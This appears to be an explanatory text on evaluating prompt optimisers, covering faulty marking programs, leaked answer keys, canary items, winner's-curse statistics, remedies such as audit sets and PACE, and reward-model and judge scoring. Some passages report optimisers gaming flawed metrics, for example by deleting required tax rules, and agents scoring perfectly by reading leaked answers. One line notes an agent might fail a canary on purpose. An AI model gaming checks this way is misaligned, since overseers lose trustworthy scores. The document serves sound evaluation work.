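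Giving every failure the worst score can penalise a prompt for failures it didn't cause. Giummarra and colleagues scored failed calls as zero in their comparison of GEPA with SkillOpt, an optimiser that edits a file of written advice placed in front of the task. In one set of 250 maths problems, nine calls timed out with SkillOpt's file and one with each of the other prompts. SkillOpt's accuracy was 0.864 with the timeouts included and 0.896 without them. Timeouts can result from an overloaded server or from a prompt that makes the model write too much, so the program should log the reason for each failure along with the score.

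Limits on output length produce a related failure. In a preregistered experiment, *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) optimised prompts for HotpotQA with GEPA, TextGrad and MIPROv2, an optimiser that fits a statistical model to its earlier scores. The starting prompt asked for only a JSON object, but the marking program accepted the first JSON object anywhere in the reply. All three optimisers found prompts that made the model reason before giving the object. When replies were capped at 200 tokens, between 14% and 47% of replies ended before any answer appeared. Exact match still rose from 0.193 to between 0.406 and 0.536.

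When Han and Kim raised the cap to 1,024 tokens, every reply was readable and exact match reached 0.549 to 0.639. But 26% to 62% of the replies still had reasoning before the JSON object, and software that accepts only bare JSON would reject those replies. If other software will read the outputs, the marking program should parse them the same way, under the same length limit.

### Wrong labels and leaked answers

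Everything so far assumes that the answer key is right. In one of Wahi's systems, a program converted reviewers' comments on contracts into labels by looking for a particular piece of text. When the text was missing, it recorded the contract as compliant, even if the reviewer had described a violation. One such contract lacked legally required tax clauses. The model correctly reported the omission, but the metric counted the report as a false alarm. The optimiser then raised the score by deleting the tax rules from the prompt, which made the prompt worse.

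*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, uses a simple method to find possible labelling errors. It runs several models and flags any item on which at least half of them choose the same answer but the key has a different one. When the auditors checked about 1,000 flagged items against sources, 23.8% had a wrong label, while in 65.4% the key was right and the models were wrong. Replacing every flagged label with the most popular answer would therefore have introduced many more errors than it fixed. Agreement between models is useful for choosing which items to check, but it isn't enough to justify changing a label.

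A correct answer key is no use if the system under test can read it. In Wahi's early runs, agents had access to material that contained the expected answers. On a set of 47 contract questions, an agent scored 100% with that access and 68.1% without it. Across six sets of items, every run with access scored 100%, while runs without it scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

A badly written item revealed the leak. Its key required the model to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a serious violation, which no sensible reading of the contract would produce, yet the runs exposed to the leak passed it. Wahi now plants such items deliberately and calls them canaries. A run unaffected by a leak always fails the canary, so its best possible score on 47 items is 46, and a perfect score triggers an investigation before anyone trusts the result.

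A canary works best when the answer is free text, because a multiple-choice canary with four options will pass a quarter of the time by luck. It belongs in the selection or test set, because a proposer that can read the canary may write a rule to satisfy it and cause a false alarm. In the selection set, a canary lowers the scores of all prompts that don't exploit a leak by the same amount, so it doesn't affect their ranking. It can miss a leak that exposes only some of the answers, or an agent that fails the canary on purpose.

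Wahi's evidence is a field report by one author about private systems, with sets of 9 to 100 items (most under 20), models from a single family and one run for each figure. It can't show how common these failures are, but some of the contrasts are too large to be due to chance. Repeating a run usually changed the result by no more than one item, while the gap between 100% and 68.1% is 15 items. The fall in mean error from 0.96 to 0.92 is tiny by comparison, and mattered only because the optimiser acted on it.

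### Gains in correctness and gains in format

Even with a sound answer key and no leaks, a score can rise because the model solves more problems or because the program can read more of its answers. Giummarra and colleagues examine this in unusual detail. The table shows their test results, measured by exact match on 250 MATH-500 problems and F1 on 500 HotpotQA questions.

| Task and model | Starting prompt | GEPA | SkillOpt | Handwritten prompt |
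|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.852 | 0.908 | 0.856 | 0.872 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3.8-27B | 0.828 | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.868 |
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.815 | 0.809 | 0.753 | 0.794 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3.8-27B | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.789 | 0.797 |

For DeepSeek on MATH-500, GEPA's prompt turned 18 wrong marks into right ones and 4 right into wrong, a net gain of 14 problems. In 12 of the 18, the model had used up its 4,096 tokens under the starting prompt without showing an answer. In the other 6, it had given the right value in a form that the grading program rejected, such as 106 where the key had 106°. A review of all 22 changed marks found no case in which the new prompt had corrected faulty mathematics.

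The reward gave credit for format. A correct answer added 0.65, a readable box 0.20 and a completed call 0.15, so a wrong answer in a readable box still scored 0.35.

On Qwen, GEPA's prompt newly solved 22 problems and failed 3 that the starting prompt had solved. Giummarra and colleagues describe this as a gain in correctness, because only one call failed under each prompt. But on DeepSeek, all 250 calls under the starting prompt counted as successful, including the 12 that showed no answer. Qwen could have had the same problem, and the study reports no item-by-item audit for it. In the study's subject breakdown, 15 of the 19 net gains came from 52 problems in intermediate algebra. Better working or fewer unfinished answers would explain this equally well.

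Some of these gains are worth having. A user who gets no answer within 4,096 tokens benefits when the model finishes, whereas a missing degree sign matters only if something downstream needs it. The outputs from both prompts can be saved and marked again with a more tolerant checker and a higher token limit, and any part of the gain that disappears was due to format or length. For questions with fixed options, *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025) suggests a simpler measure, the response error rate, which is the share of replies that don't begin with a valid option. If accuracy rises while this rate falls by a similar amount, the improvement is probably in the format.

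An optimiser's edits can also lower the score by changing the answer format. On HotpotQA, the SkillOpt edit for DeepSeek encouraged full phrases, such as "8,211 at the 2010 census" where the answer key had "8,211". That answer scores zero on exact match and 0.40 on F1. The edit had raised the selection score by 0.8 points, well within the study's own estimate of the noise, but F1 on the test set fell by 6.2 points.

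GEPA gained nothing on HotpotQA for either model in Giummarra and colleagues' study, but it raised exact match by 34 points in Han and Kim's. The studies used different models and different starting prompts. Giummarra and colleagues began with an instruction to reply with the short answer only, and DeepSeek's exact match was already 0.672. Han and Kim allowed answers of up to 20 words and began at 0.193. Shorter answers and visible reasoning may each account for part of Han and Kim's gain, but they did not test the two separately.

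### Testing the metric before optimising

Most of these faults would have shown up if someone had fed the marking program a few dozen invented outputs before the first run.

| Feed the program | It should return | Fault this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The key's own answer to every item | Full marks | Bad extraction, keys attached to the wrong items |
| An empty output | The worst score, with the reason logged | Default scores |
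| Prose without an answer, or JSON cut off halfway | The worst score, without a crash | Silent fallbacks |
| Correct content in a different structure, such as a list | Full marks if the eventual user could read it, otherwise a logged failure | Crashes that look like wrong answers |
| Correct answers in other words, units or notation | Full marks | Over-strict matching |
| Wrong answers in perfect format, with one number or a "not" changed | The worst score | Overlap thresholds, credit for format |
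| The same plausible answer to every item | A score clearly worse than the starting prompt's | A metric that rewards guessing |

The reworded answers deserve the most effort. Fifty are enough to find a gross fault, but if the program accepts all 50, its true rejection rate could still be as high as 6% (95% upper bound). The best rewordings come from the task model's own outputs, because invented ones tend to miss the phrasings it uses. For reinforcement learning, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. The equivalent for a prompt optimiser is to hand-mark a sample of outputs from the starting prompt and another from the winning prompt. If the program rejects 10% of the correct answers in the first sample and 1% in the second, as in the earlier example, part of the measured gain came from the program wrongly rejecting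 fewer answers.

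## How many held-out items are needed, and how far the winning score overstates the gain

Even when a marking program makes no mistakes, the winning prompt's score on the selection set is partly due to luck. Statisticians call the resulting overestimate the winner's curse. Its size depends on the number of items, the number of candidate prompts and how often the prompts' results differ on the same item.

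### The noise in one comparison

When two prompts run on the same n items, each marked right or wrong, the noise in the comparison depends on how often their marks differ. Let q be the share of items on which they do and Δ the true gain. The item-by-item differences average Δ and their squares average q, so their variance is

v = q − Δ²

and the standard error of the measured gain is √(v/n).

If the new prompt fixes 8% of items and breaks 4%, then q is 0.12, Δ is 0.04 and v is about 0.118. On 100 items, the standard error is 3.4 points, nearly as large as the gain. If the two prompts were run on separate sets of 100 items, with accuracies near 70%, the standard error would rise to about 6.5 points, because one set might be easier than the other.

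Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, found values of v from about 0.03 to 0.2 when Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. These values give a standard error of 4 to 11 points on 16 items, and 1 to 3 points on 256. Some of this noise comes from changes in server load, which slightly alter the model's outputs. On GSM8K, these changes caused up to 9.8% of items to be marked differently between runs of the same starting instruction.

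In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) optimised the prompts of a panel of three model agents that judge whether a text supports a claim. Two of the optimised versions each scored 16 out of 24 on the development set. On 120 other items, one scored 59.2% and the other 50.8%, while the original prompts scored 53.3%. The scores on the 24 items didn't show that one version was an improvement and the other probably wasn't. The better version's gain of 5.8 points over the original had an uncorrected p-value of 0.016, but it was no longer significant once Ji allowed for having tested seven alternatives.

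### Keeping the best of many candidates

Now suppose that an optimiser tries k candidates and none is truly better or worse than the starting prompt. Each measured gain is then roughly a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ/√n, where σ = √v. If the draws are independent, the largest of them averages

κₖ σ/√n

where κₖ is the expected maximum of k standard normal variables. It is 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.49 for 9, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. Many papers use the approximation √(2 ln k), which is too high for small k: it gives 1.67 for 4 candidates and 2.10 for 9.

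Giummarra and colleagues applied the approximation to their own runs. When GEPA optimised DeepSeek's prompt for HotpotQA, it scored nine candidates on 100 selection items. With σ at 0.181, the standard error was 1.81 points. If none of the nine candidates had any real gain, the best would still appear to gain 3.8 points on average according to the approximation, or 2.7 according to the exact expected maximum. They also ran a simulation on the real data, in which they centred the item-by-item differences on zero, flipped their signs at random and kept the best of nine simulated candidates. The median gain of the winner over 20,000 repetitions was 2.6 points. GEPA's measured gain was only 1.3 points, and the chosen prompt scored 0.8 points below the starting prompt on the test set.

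The table gives results in points for all four DeepSeek runs. GEPA is measured by the study's combined score, SkillOpt on MATH-500 by exact match, and SkillOpt on HotpotQA by F1.

| Run | Items | Candidates | √(2 ln k) rule | Simulated median (95th percentile) | Gain on selection set | Gain on test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 100 | 9 | 3.8 | 2.6 (4.6) | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 20 | 7.9 | 5.9 (9.1) | 0.8 | −6.2 |
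| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 50 | 20 | 8.3 | 6.2 (9.8) | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 100 | 3 | 3.4 | 1.9 (4.9) | 6.0 | 4.4 |

Only the last gain was larger than luck would usually produce, and only that gain carried over to the test set. The raw gain means little without the number of candidates and items behind it. One of the two 6-point gains came from 3 candidates on 100 items, and the other came from 20 candidates on 50.

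Four runs are too few to validate a threshold, and a large gain on the selection set can still disappear. With Qwen on HotpotQA, SkillOpt gained 15.6 points on the selection set but lost 3.2 on the test set. Luck may not fully explain the difference, because the two figures use different baselines. The selection gain is relative to a one-line skill file that scored 0.620, while the test loss is relative to a plain prompt that scored 0.822.

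The formula also assumes independent candidates, whereas rewrites of one prompt tend to succeed and fail on the same items. The general pattern still holds. *The Price of Choosing Examples* (2026) measured the effect when worked examples were chosen for a prompt, over 30 combinations of candidate number and set size. The winner's overstatement closely tracked √(ln k / n) for both models tested. With 64 candidates and 64 items, it averaged 2.3 points for one model and 2.8 for the other. The theoretical upper bound on that average was 18 points, so subtracting the bound from a measured gain would cancel out most real improvements.

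### How much of the winner's lead is real

Candidates usually differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang's model separates that part from the part due to luck.

1. The proposer writes K rewrites of the current prompt. Their true gains vary around some average, with standard deviation s.
2. The optimiser measures each gain on the same n items. Every measurement contains a shared error, because the current prompt may have been lucky or unlucky on those items, and an error of the candidate's own, with standard deviation e.
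3. The shared error raises or lowers all K measurements together, so it doesn't affect which candidate wins. Within the batch, the measured gains have variance s² + e².
4. The winner's measured lead over the average of its batch is therefore κ_K √(s² + e²) on average.
5. Only a fraction h of that lead is real, where

h = s² / (s² + e²)

The expected overstatement is the remainder, (1 − h) κ_K √(s² + e²), plus the average shared error, which is zero on fresh items.

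For example, suppose the true gains of four rewrites have a standard deviation of 5 points, and v is 0.1. Hu and Tang found that the candidates' own errors make up 44% to 60% of the noise variance, so let e² be 0.05/n.

| Items | Real fraction h | Measured lead | Real lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.44 | 7.7 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| 64 | 0.76 | 5.9 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| 256 | 0.93 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

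A larger set gives a more honest score and also picks a better prompt, although the better prompt has the lower measured lead.

Multiplying the winner's measured lead over its batch by h can correct the overstatement, a method called shrinkage. A program can estimate h from its own logs. To get e², it halves the per-item variance of the difference between two candidates' marks and divides by n. To get s², it subtracts e² from the variance of the measured gains. Hu and Tang checked the model by scoring every candidate on hundreds of held-out items. Across nine settings, the predicted real fraction was off by 0.064 on average. With 16 items, the real fraction ranged from 1% to 51% across settings.

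The best rewrite in a batch may not improve on the current prompt, because the average rewrite often makes things worse. Once a first rewrite had replaced the one-sentence starting instruction, only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the prompt they were meant to replace. An optimiser that accepts any measured improvement will therefore accept many edits that scored well by luck. A rewrite that is worse by one standard error still scores better than the current prompt about 16% of the time. When it does, the measured change overstates the true change by 1.53 standard errors on average, which is 12 points on 16 items if v is 0.1.

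### What happens over a complete run

The model assumes fresh items for each decision, but most optimisers reuse one selection set throughout. Hu and Tang studied the effect of reuse in a pre-registered experiment. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters rewrote their own instructions for up to 20 generations, producing four rewrites per generation. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K. The failures shown to the proposer came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. Hu and Tang measured the true result on another 600 items and ran each condition eight times.

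The table shows the results of greedy acceptance, which keeps the best rewrite whenever it scores higher than the current prompt. The three figures in each cell are for 16, 64 and 256 selection items.

| Model and task | Final selection score minus held-out accuracy | Real gain on held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 / 8.0 / 1.4 | 13.7 / 18.5 / 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 / 5.4 / 1.3 | 14.0 / 19.8 / 20.4 |
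| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 / 5.3 / 2.7 | −0.6 / 0.0 / −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 / 12.2 / 4.9 | 1.5 / −1.1 / 3.1 |

With 16 items, the final selection score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points; with 256 items, it did so by 1 to 5. The drop was statistically significant on every dataset except Banking77 (p = 0.058). The larger set also produced better prompts on TREC, but not detectably better ones on GSM8K, where there seems to have been little room for improvement. On Banking77 with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy fell slightly.

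For edits accepted in the first generation, before any items were reused, the model predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points on 16 items, and the observed average was 9.1. The agreement is partly luck, since the prediction was 4 points too high in one setting and 6 too low in another. Later edits overstated their gains by less than the model predicts. Hu and Tang suggest that this is because the current prompt owes part of its score to luck on these items, so a later rewrite has to beat an inflated score. This lock-in, as they call it, may block some good edits, but it also keeps out bad ones. In one exploratory setting, with three runs per condition, drawing a new selection set for every generation doubled the number of accepted edits but reduced the final gain from 21.3 to 14.4 points.

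Stricter acceptance rules seem the obvious answer, but none of the three in the pre-registered study beat greedy acceptance over complete runs.

- McNemar's test looks only at the items that one prompt solves and the other doesn't, and accepts a rewrite if such a lopsided split would be unlikely by chance. On 16 items at the 5% level, a rewrite needs at least five wins and no losses, which is a measured gain of 31 points. The test accepted three edits in 16 TREC runs and ended 7.4 points below greedy acceptance for the smaller model and 12.3 below for the larger.
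- A Bayesian rule used pilot runs to estimate how often rewrites help, and accepted a rewrite only if its expected true gain was positive. It ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance, with a 95% interval from −4.3 to 0.1.
- Select-then-confirm chose the best rewrite on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. It ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance, a difference that could be chance.

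The same kinds of rule did help with single decisions on fresh items. With 16 items, greedy decisions lowered accuracy by an average of 0.47 points, while decisions made with the Bayesian rule raised it by 0.28. Over a whole run, lock-in may already provide some of that caution, though Hu and Tang did not isolate the cause.

### Overstatement in GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang also tested two published optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2. Qwen3.5-4B did the tasks, Qwen3.8-27B wrote the prompts, and each condition had five runs. The table compares the gain on each optimiser's selection set with the gain on 600 held-out items, after 1,000 scored outputs for GEPA and 24 trials for MIPROv2.

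| Optimiser and task | 16 items: reported gain | 16 items: real gain | 256 items: reported gain | 256 items: real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

On TREC with 16 items, half of the gain in GEPA's validation score was real. The optimisers use validation scores to choose prompts. GEPA's published results are not affected, because Agrawal and colleagues measured them on separate test sets.

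The larger selection set doubled MIPROv2's real gain on TREC but made no difference to GEPA's, probably because of how each method uses its budget of scored outputs. MIPROv2 had nearly the same list of proposed instructions under both conditions, so more items meant a better choice among them. GEPA has to score each new candidate on the selection set, so a larger set leaves room for fewer candidates. After 1,000 scored outputs, it had found only three candidates with 256 items and had made a tenth as many rewriting attempts as with 16. At 2,250 outputs, it had 9 candidates with 256 items and 91 with 16, but the real gains on TREC were almost the same, at 19.0 and 18.5 points.

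The overstatement matters most when the starting prompt is already good. When Hu and Tang restarted GEPA from one of its own best prompts with 16 items, the reported gain was another 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gain was 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77.

Some studies find smaller gaps. In 12 runs where validation accuracy rose, Mitra and Mahmud saw test accuracy rise in nine and fall by one item in the other three. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the average gain was 2.9 points on validation items and 2.6 on test items. On their other benchmarks, it was 15.0 points on validation items and 8.9 on test items. Their optimisers also learned from the validation items, so part of that difference may come from prompts fitted to particular questions. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026)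 reports little difference between 150 medical notes used to refine prompts and 150 notes scored once at the end. However, it measured agreement between different prompts' outputs, which may not behave like accuracy.

### Comparing the remedies

A larger selection set reduces the bias, but scoring each candidate then takes more runs. Cross-validation, the usual way to get more out of a small dataset, helps less with prompts than with trained models. As *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains, the model's weights don't change, so a prompt gives the same answer to an item whichever fold the item is in.

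The simplest way to measure the gain accurately is to score the starting and final prompts on an audit set, made up of items that played no part in the choice. Hu and Tang compared this with the alternatives over 151 runs that used 16 selection items. The selection set overstated the gain by 10.8 points on average, with a root-mean-square error of 15.5. Shrinkage needed no extra evaluations and removed nearly all of the average bias, but its root-mean-square error was still 10.7 points because the correction was too strong on TREC and too weak elsewhere. An audit on 64 items had no average bias and a root-mean-square error of 5.7 points. It took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of the number used in the search.

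An error of 5.7 points is still about as large as the average true gain in those runs, 6.2 points. With 256 selection items, the estimate from the selection set had an error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for a 64-item audit, though it was still 1.8 points too high on average. So a small audit is most useful when the selection set is also small. An audit doesn't remove any systematic error in the scorer, because it changes only the items.

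An audit set loses its value if its results guide further changes. In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with 10,000 training items and 10,000 holdout items whose attributes and labels were random, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. They kept attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and built a classifier from 500 of them, which scored over 63% on the holdout set.

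Their remedy, Thresholdout, limits what each check reveals. It computes a score on both the training set and the holdout set. If the two scores are within a threshold, such as 4 points plus a little random noise, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. Otherwise it returns the holdout score with noise added. The number of valid checks can then grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of checks where the scores differ by more than the threshold stays below a limit that grows with the square of that size. For a prompt optimiser, the selection set would take the place of the training set. But the guarantee needs a large holdout set, and a 4-point tolerance is as big as many of the gains being measured, so the method suits a benchmark with thousands of items better than a typical prompt search.

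*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) instead limits the chance of accepting an edit that is no improvement, one decision at a time. It treats the comparison as a series of bets, starting with a wealth of 1 and ignoring items on which the two prompts get the same mark. On each remaining item it stakes half its wealth on the new prompt, which multiplies the wealth by 1.5 after a win and by 0.5 after a loss. It accepts the new prompt as soon as the wealth reaches 20, without testing further items. If the new prompt is no better, the bets are at best fair, so the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however many items are tested.

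In Shawn's tests with small Qwen models and no real improvement available, greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were useless or harmful. PACE made fewer than one change per run. When Shawn planted one large improvement among noisy proposals, PACE accepted only that improvement and used about 18% fewer runs than greedy acceptance. With a smaller planted improvement of 18 points, PACE gained 14 points and greedy acceptance gained all 18.

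The guarantee covers one candidate at a time, so 80 worthless candidates could still lead to four false acceptances. It also assumes fresh items and a candidate that the optimiser didn't pick as the best of several. The larger drawback is that PACE misses modest gains. It accepts a new prompt only after at least eight more wins than losses, a margin that is rare with 16 items. When each bet is half the wealth, the wealth tends to grow only if the new prompt wins more than 63% of the items on which the two prompts differ. Suppose the new prompt alone solves 6.5% of items and the old one alone solves 3.5%, a true gain of 3 points. PACE would then need roughly 1,400 items to accept the new prompt. Betting 30% of the wealth would cut that to about 650.

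*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents SIREN, a method for estimating the score to report once the search has ended. SIREN takes a fixed shortlist of prompts and a separate pool of items. It splits the pool in half at random, uses one half to give each prompt a weight that rises with its score, and computes the weighted average score on the other half. It then averages the results of ten such splits and calculates a confidence interval that accounts for the selection. In tests with 11 models on maths and law questions, the best prompt's score on the whole pool averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, while SIREN's estimate stayed within 0.2 points of it.

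The reference value, however, is the expected score of SIREN's weighting rule, which barely favours the better prompts. At the default setting, two prompts with accuracies of 70% and 60% get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%. SIREN therefore estimates something close to the shortlist's average score, so part of the 1 to 3 points is the real difference between the best prompt and the average one. Someone who will use only the best prompt needs an estimate of that prompt's score instead.

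| Remedy | Cost | Benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger selection set | More runs for every candidate | Less overstatement, sometimes a better prompt | Fewer candidates for the same budget |
| Shrinkage | None | Removes most of the average bias | Large errors in individual runs |
| Audit set | Two prompts on fresh items | Unbiased estimate of the gain | Noisy if small, and loses its value once it guides changes |
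| Thresholdout | A large holdout set | Many valid checks on one set | Too coarse for small gains |
| PACE | Often less than greedy acceptance | Few false acceptances | Misses modest gains |
| SIREN | The whole shortlist on a separate pool | Confidence interval that allows for selection | By default, close to a shortlist average |

### Choosing the number of items

To measure a gain with standard error E, a test set needs

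n = v / E²

With v = 0.1 and a standard error of 2 points, that is 0.1/0.02² = 250 items.

| Standard error | v = 0.03 | v = 0.1 | v = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 300 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 points | 75 | 250 | 500 |
| 3 points | 33 | 111 | 222 |
| 5 points | 12 | 40 | 80 |

You can estimate v before the search by running the starting prompt and one plausible rewrite on about 50 items from the feedback set. If their marks differ on 6 of the 50, v is about 0.12. Running the starting prompt twice is also useful, because any disagreement between the two runs is noise that the search can't remove.

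A standard error of 2 points gives a 95% interval of about 4 points either way, so 250 items can't confirm a gain of 3 points. A true gain must be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% level. With v = 0.1, that takes about 310 items for a gain of 5 points and 870 for a gain of 3.

The same reasoning gives a size for the selection set. Suppose that none of the candidates is better than the current prompt, and that half of v is the candidates' own error. Limiting the winner's expected lead from luck to 2 points then takes about 390 items with 16 candidates and 760 with 91. Few optimisers could score every candidate on that many items. It is usually better to accept some bias in the selection score and put the items into a test set, where only two prompts have to run. A test set of 250 items takes 500 runs, less than a third of the number used in the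 shortest published GEPA search.

The sets also have to be separate in content. Hu and Tang separated theirs by item number and later found that 12 TREC questions had exact copies elsewhere in the pool. Removing them didn't change the conclusions, but duplicates might affect the results more in a smaller test set, so it's worth comparing the texts before splitting.

### What may flow back from the test set

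Ideally, nothing learned from the test set should influence the prompt. Once a test result leads to another round of edits, the next prompt depends on those items, and the test set has become a selection set.

In a companion paper, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork and colleagues show that the harm from reusing held-out items depends on how much information about them reaches the search, so a small leak does little harm. Ten yes-or-no answers can lead a search to at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different outcomes, so they raise the chance of a misleading result by at most that factor. Under a standard worst-case bound (Hoeffding's inequality), 740 items are enough to measure one prompt's accuracy to within 5 points with 95% confidence. Each yes-or-no answer that guides the search adds about 140 items to that requirement. The item texts, outputs and individual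 marks reveal far more than a yes or no, so neither the proposer nor a person editing the prompt should see them.

Searching the discarded candidates for one that does better on the test set is also a form of selection. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) did this for 12 runs on detecting toxic text in several languages, and found that the best candidate on the test data beat the one the optimiser had chosen by 2.1 points. Most of that advantage was luck. Picking the candidate on one half of the test data and comparing it with the chosen one on the other half ruled out an advantage of more than 1.1 points.

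The team can safely use the test set to report the scores of the starting and final prompts with their standard errors, and to make one decision, by a rule fixed in advance, about whether to deploy the new prompt. If someone finds a wrong answer in the key, the team can correct it and re-mark both prompts' saved outputs, provided nobody then edits the prompt. If the new prompt fails and the team resumes the search, the old test items can join the selection set, and the next prompt needs new test items.

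## Building a scalar scorer for open-ended outputs

Advice and analyses of moral dilemmas have no answer key, so their reward has to come from a scalar scorer. The builder can train a model on people's comparisons, ask a judge for a grade, split the grade into rubric items, compare prompts head to head, or run a classifier for a single quality. With any of these, the builder also has to decide whose standard the scorer represents and check its scores against human judgement before the first run.

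### Reward models trained on comparisons

A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same input in which somebody has marked the better one. It is usually a language model altered to return a single number, r(x, y), for an output y to an input x. The standard training method assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

Pr(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

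where σ is the logistic function. A gap of 0 means 50%, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 2 means 88%. For each pair, with y_w the preferred answer and y_l the other, training tries to reduce the loss

L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The loss is 0.69 when both answers get the same score, 0.13 when the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower, so pairs scored in the wrong order change the weights most.

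*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences, which explains why the scores have no natural zero. Adding 5 to the scores of both answers to a question leaves the loss unchanged, and the amount added can differ between questions. A score of 2 on one question therefore needn't mean the same as a score of 2 on another.

The scores' unit is also a convention. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry by setting s to 1 in a wider family of models, where s is the scale of the noise in people's judgements. Setting s to 2 and doubling every score would give the same predicted probabilities.

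The unknown constants cancel if a prompt optimiser runs both prompts on the same items. But a fixed pass mark is still meaningless, and the average gap can mislead. If a new prompt gains 3 units on one item and loses 0.5 on each of five others, its average score rises by 0.08, yet the model predicts that people would prefer its outputs only 47% of the time. This predicted preference rate is the average of σ(new score − old score) over the items, and it always lies between 0 and 1.

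Comparing answers to different questions would give their scores a common zero point. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that the theory allows such comparisons, and that they can improve the labels because the differences in quality tend to be larger. For value judgements, they are hard to make in practice, because few people could say whether a good eulogy is better than a good recipe.

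Reward models take little compute. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), they have about 350 million to 70 billion parameters and score an output in a single pass. Their limits come mostly from the assumptions behind the formula. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that they don't allow for ties, reduce every quality to one number, favour long answers, and rely on the assumption that preferences are transitive.

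*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an exact test for transitivity. The test converts each preference probability into log-odds and adds them up around any cycle of answers. Bradley–Terry scores fit the preferences exactly only if every such sum is zero. For example, if 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the log-odds are about 1 each, so an exact fit requires about 88% to prefer A to C. If most people prefer C to A, training still returns scores, but they predict at least one of the three comparisons wrongly. But preferences can pass the test and still produce the wrong scores. If people consistently favour familiar formats, the model can learn that habit as if it were quality.

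A reward model also gives no reasons, so the proposer in an optimiser like GEPA has only numbers to read. Kim, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Agnostic Prompt Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, worked around this with a second language model. It reads earlier prompts with their scores and writes a short hint about what seems to score well, such as full-body portraits with detailed hands. On one measure of image quality, the optimised prompts scored 0.683 with hints and 0.565 without. The hints describe what the scorer rewards, which may differ from what people prefer.

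### A judge that grades one output at a time

A judge needs no training data. The builder writes a prompt containing the input, the output and a scale, and the judge replies with a grade. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scales on six benchmarks and found that judges agreed best with people on a scale of 0 to 5 and worst on 0 to 10. Judges were also inconsistent across scales. A judge that gives an output 4 out of 5 may not give it 8 out of 10, so the scale shouldn't change during a run.

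Grades tend to bunch near the top. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025), the open model Llama 3.3 graded answers to real search queries on a scale of 1 to 5, with a reference answer for comparison. Answers produced with prompts from two optimisers averaged 4.68 and 4.50. If every grade was a 4 or a 5, then 68% and 50% of the answers got a 5, and the five-point scale was in effect pass or fail. Four other judges gave the better set averages from 4.45 to 4.61. All five judges ranked the two sets the same way, with gaps of 0.09 to 0.20, so the difference between prompts was more dependable than the average grade itself.

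Anchors, descriptions of what each grade requires, can spread the grades out. AWS's *Define evaluation methods*, a guide for customers of Amazon's cloud service, recommends describing behaviour instead of using adjectives. For example, "names every party affected" is easier to apply than "thorough". The guide also suggests asking for the justification before the number and, since judges drift towards high grades, including a worked example with a less than perfect grade. If the judge's output probabilities are available, weighting each grade by its probability and averaging gives a finer score. A judge that puts 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 5 returns 4.4.

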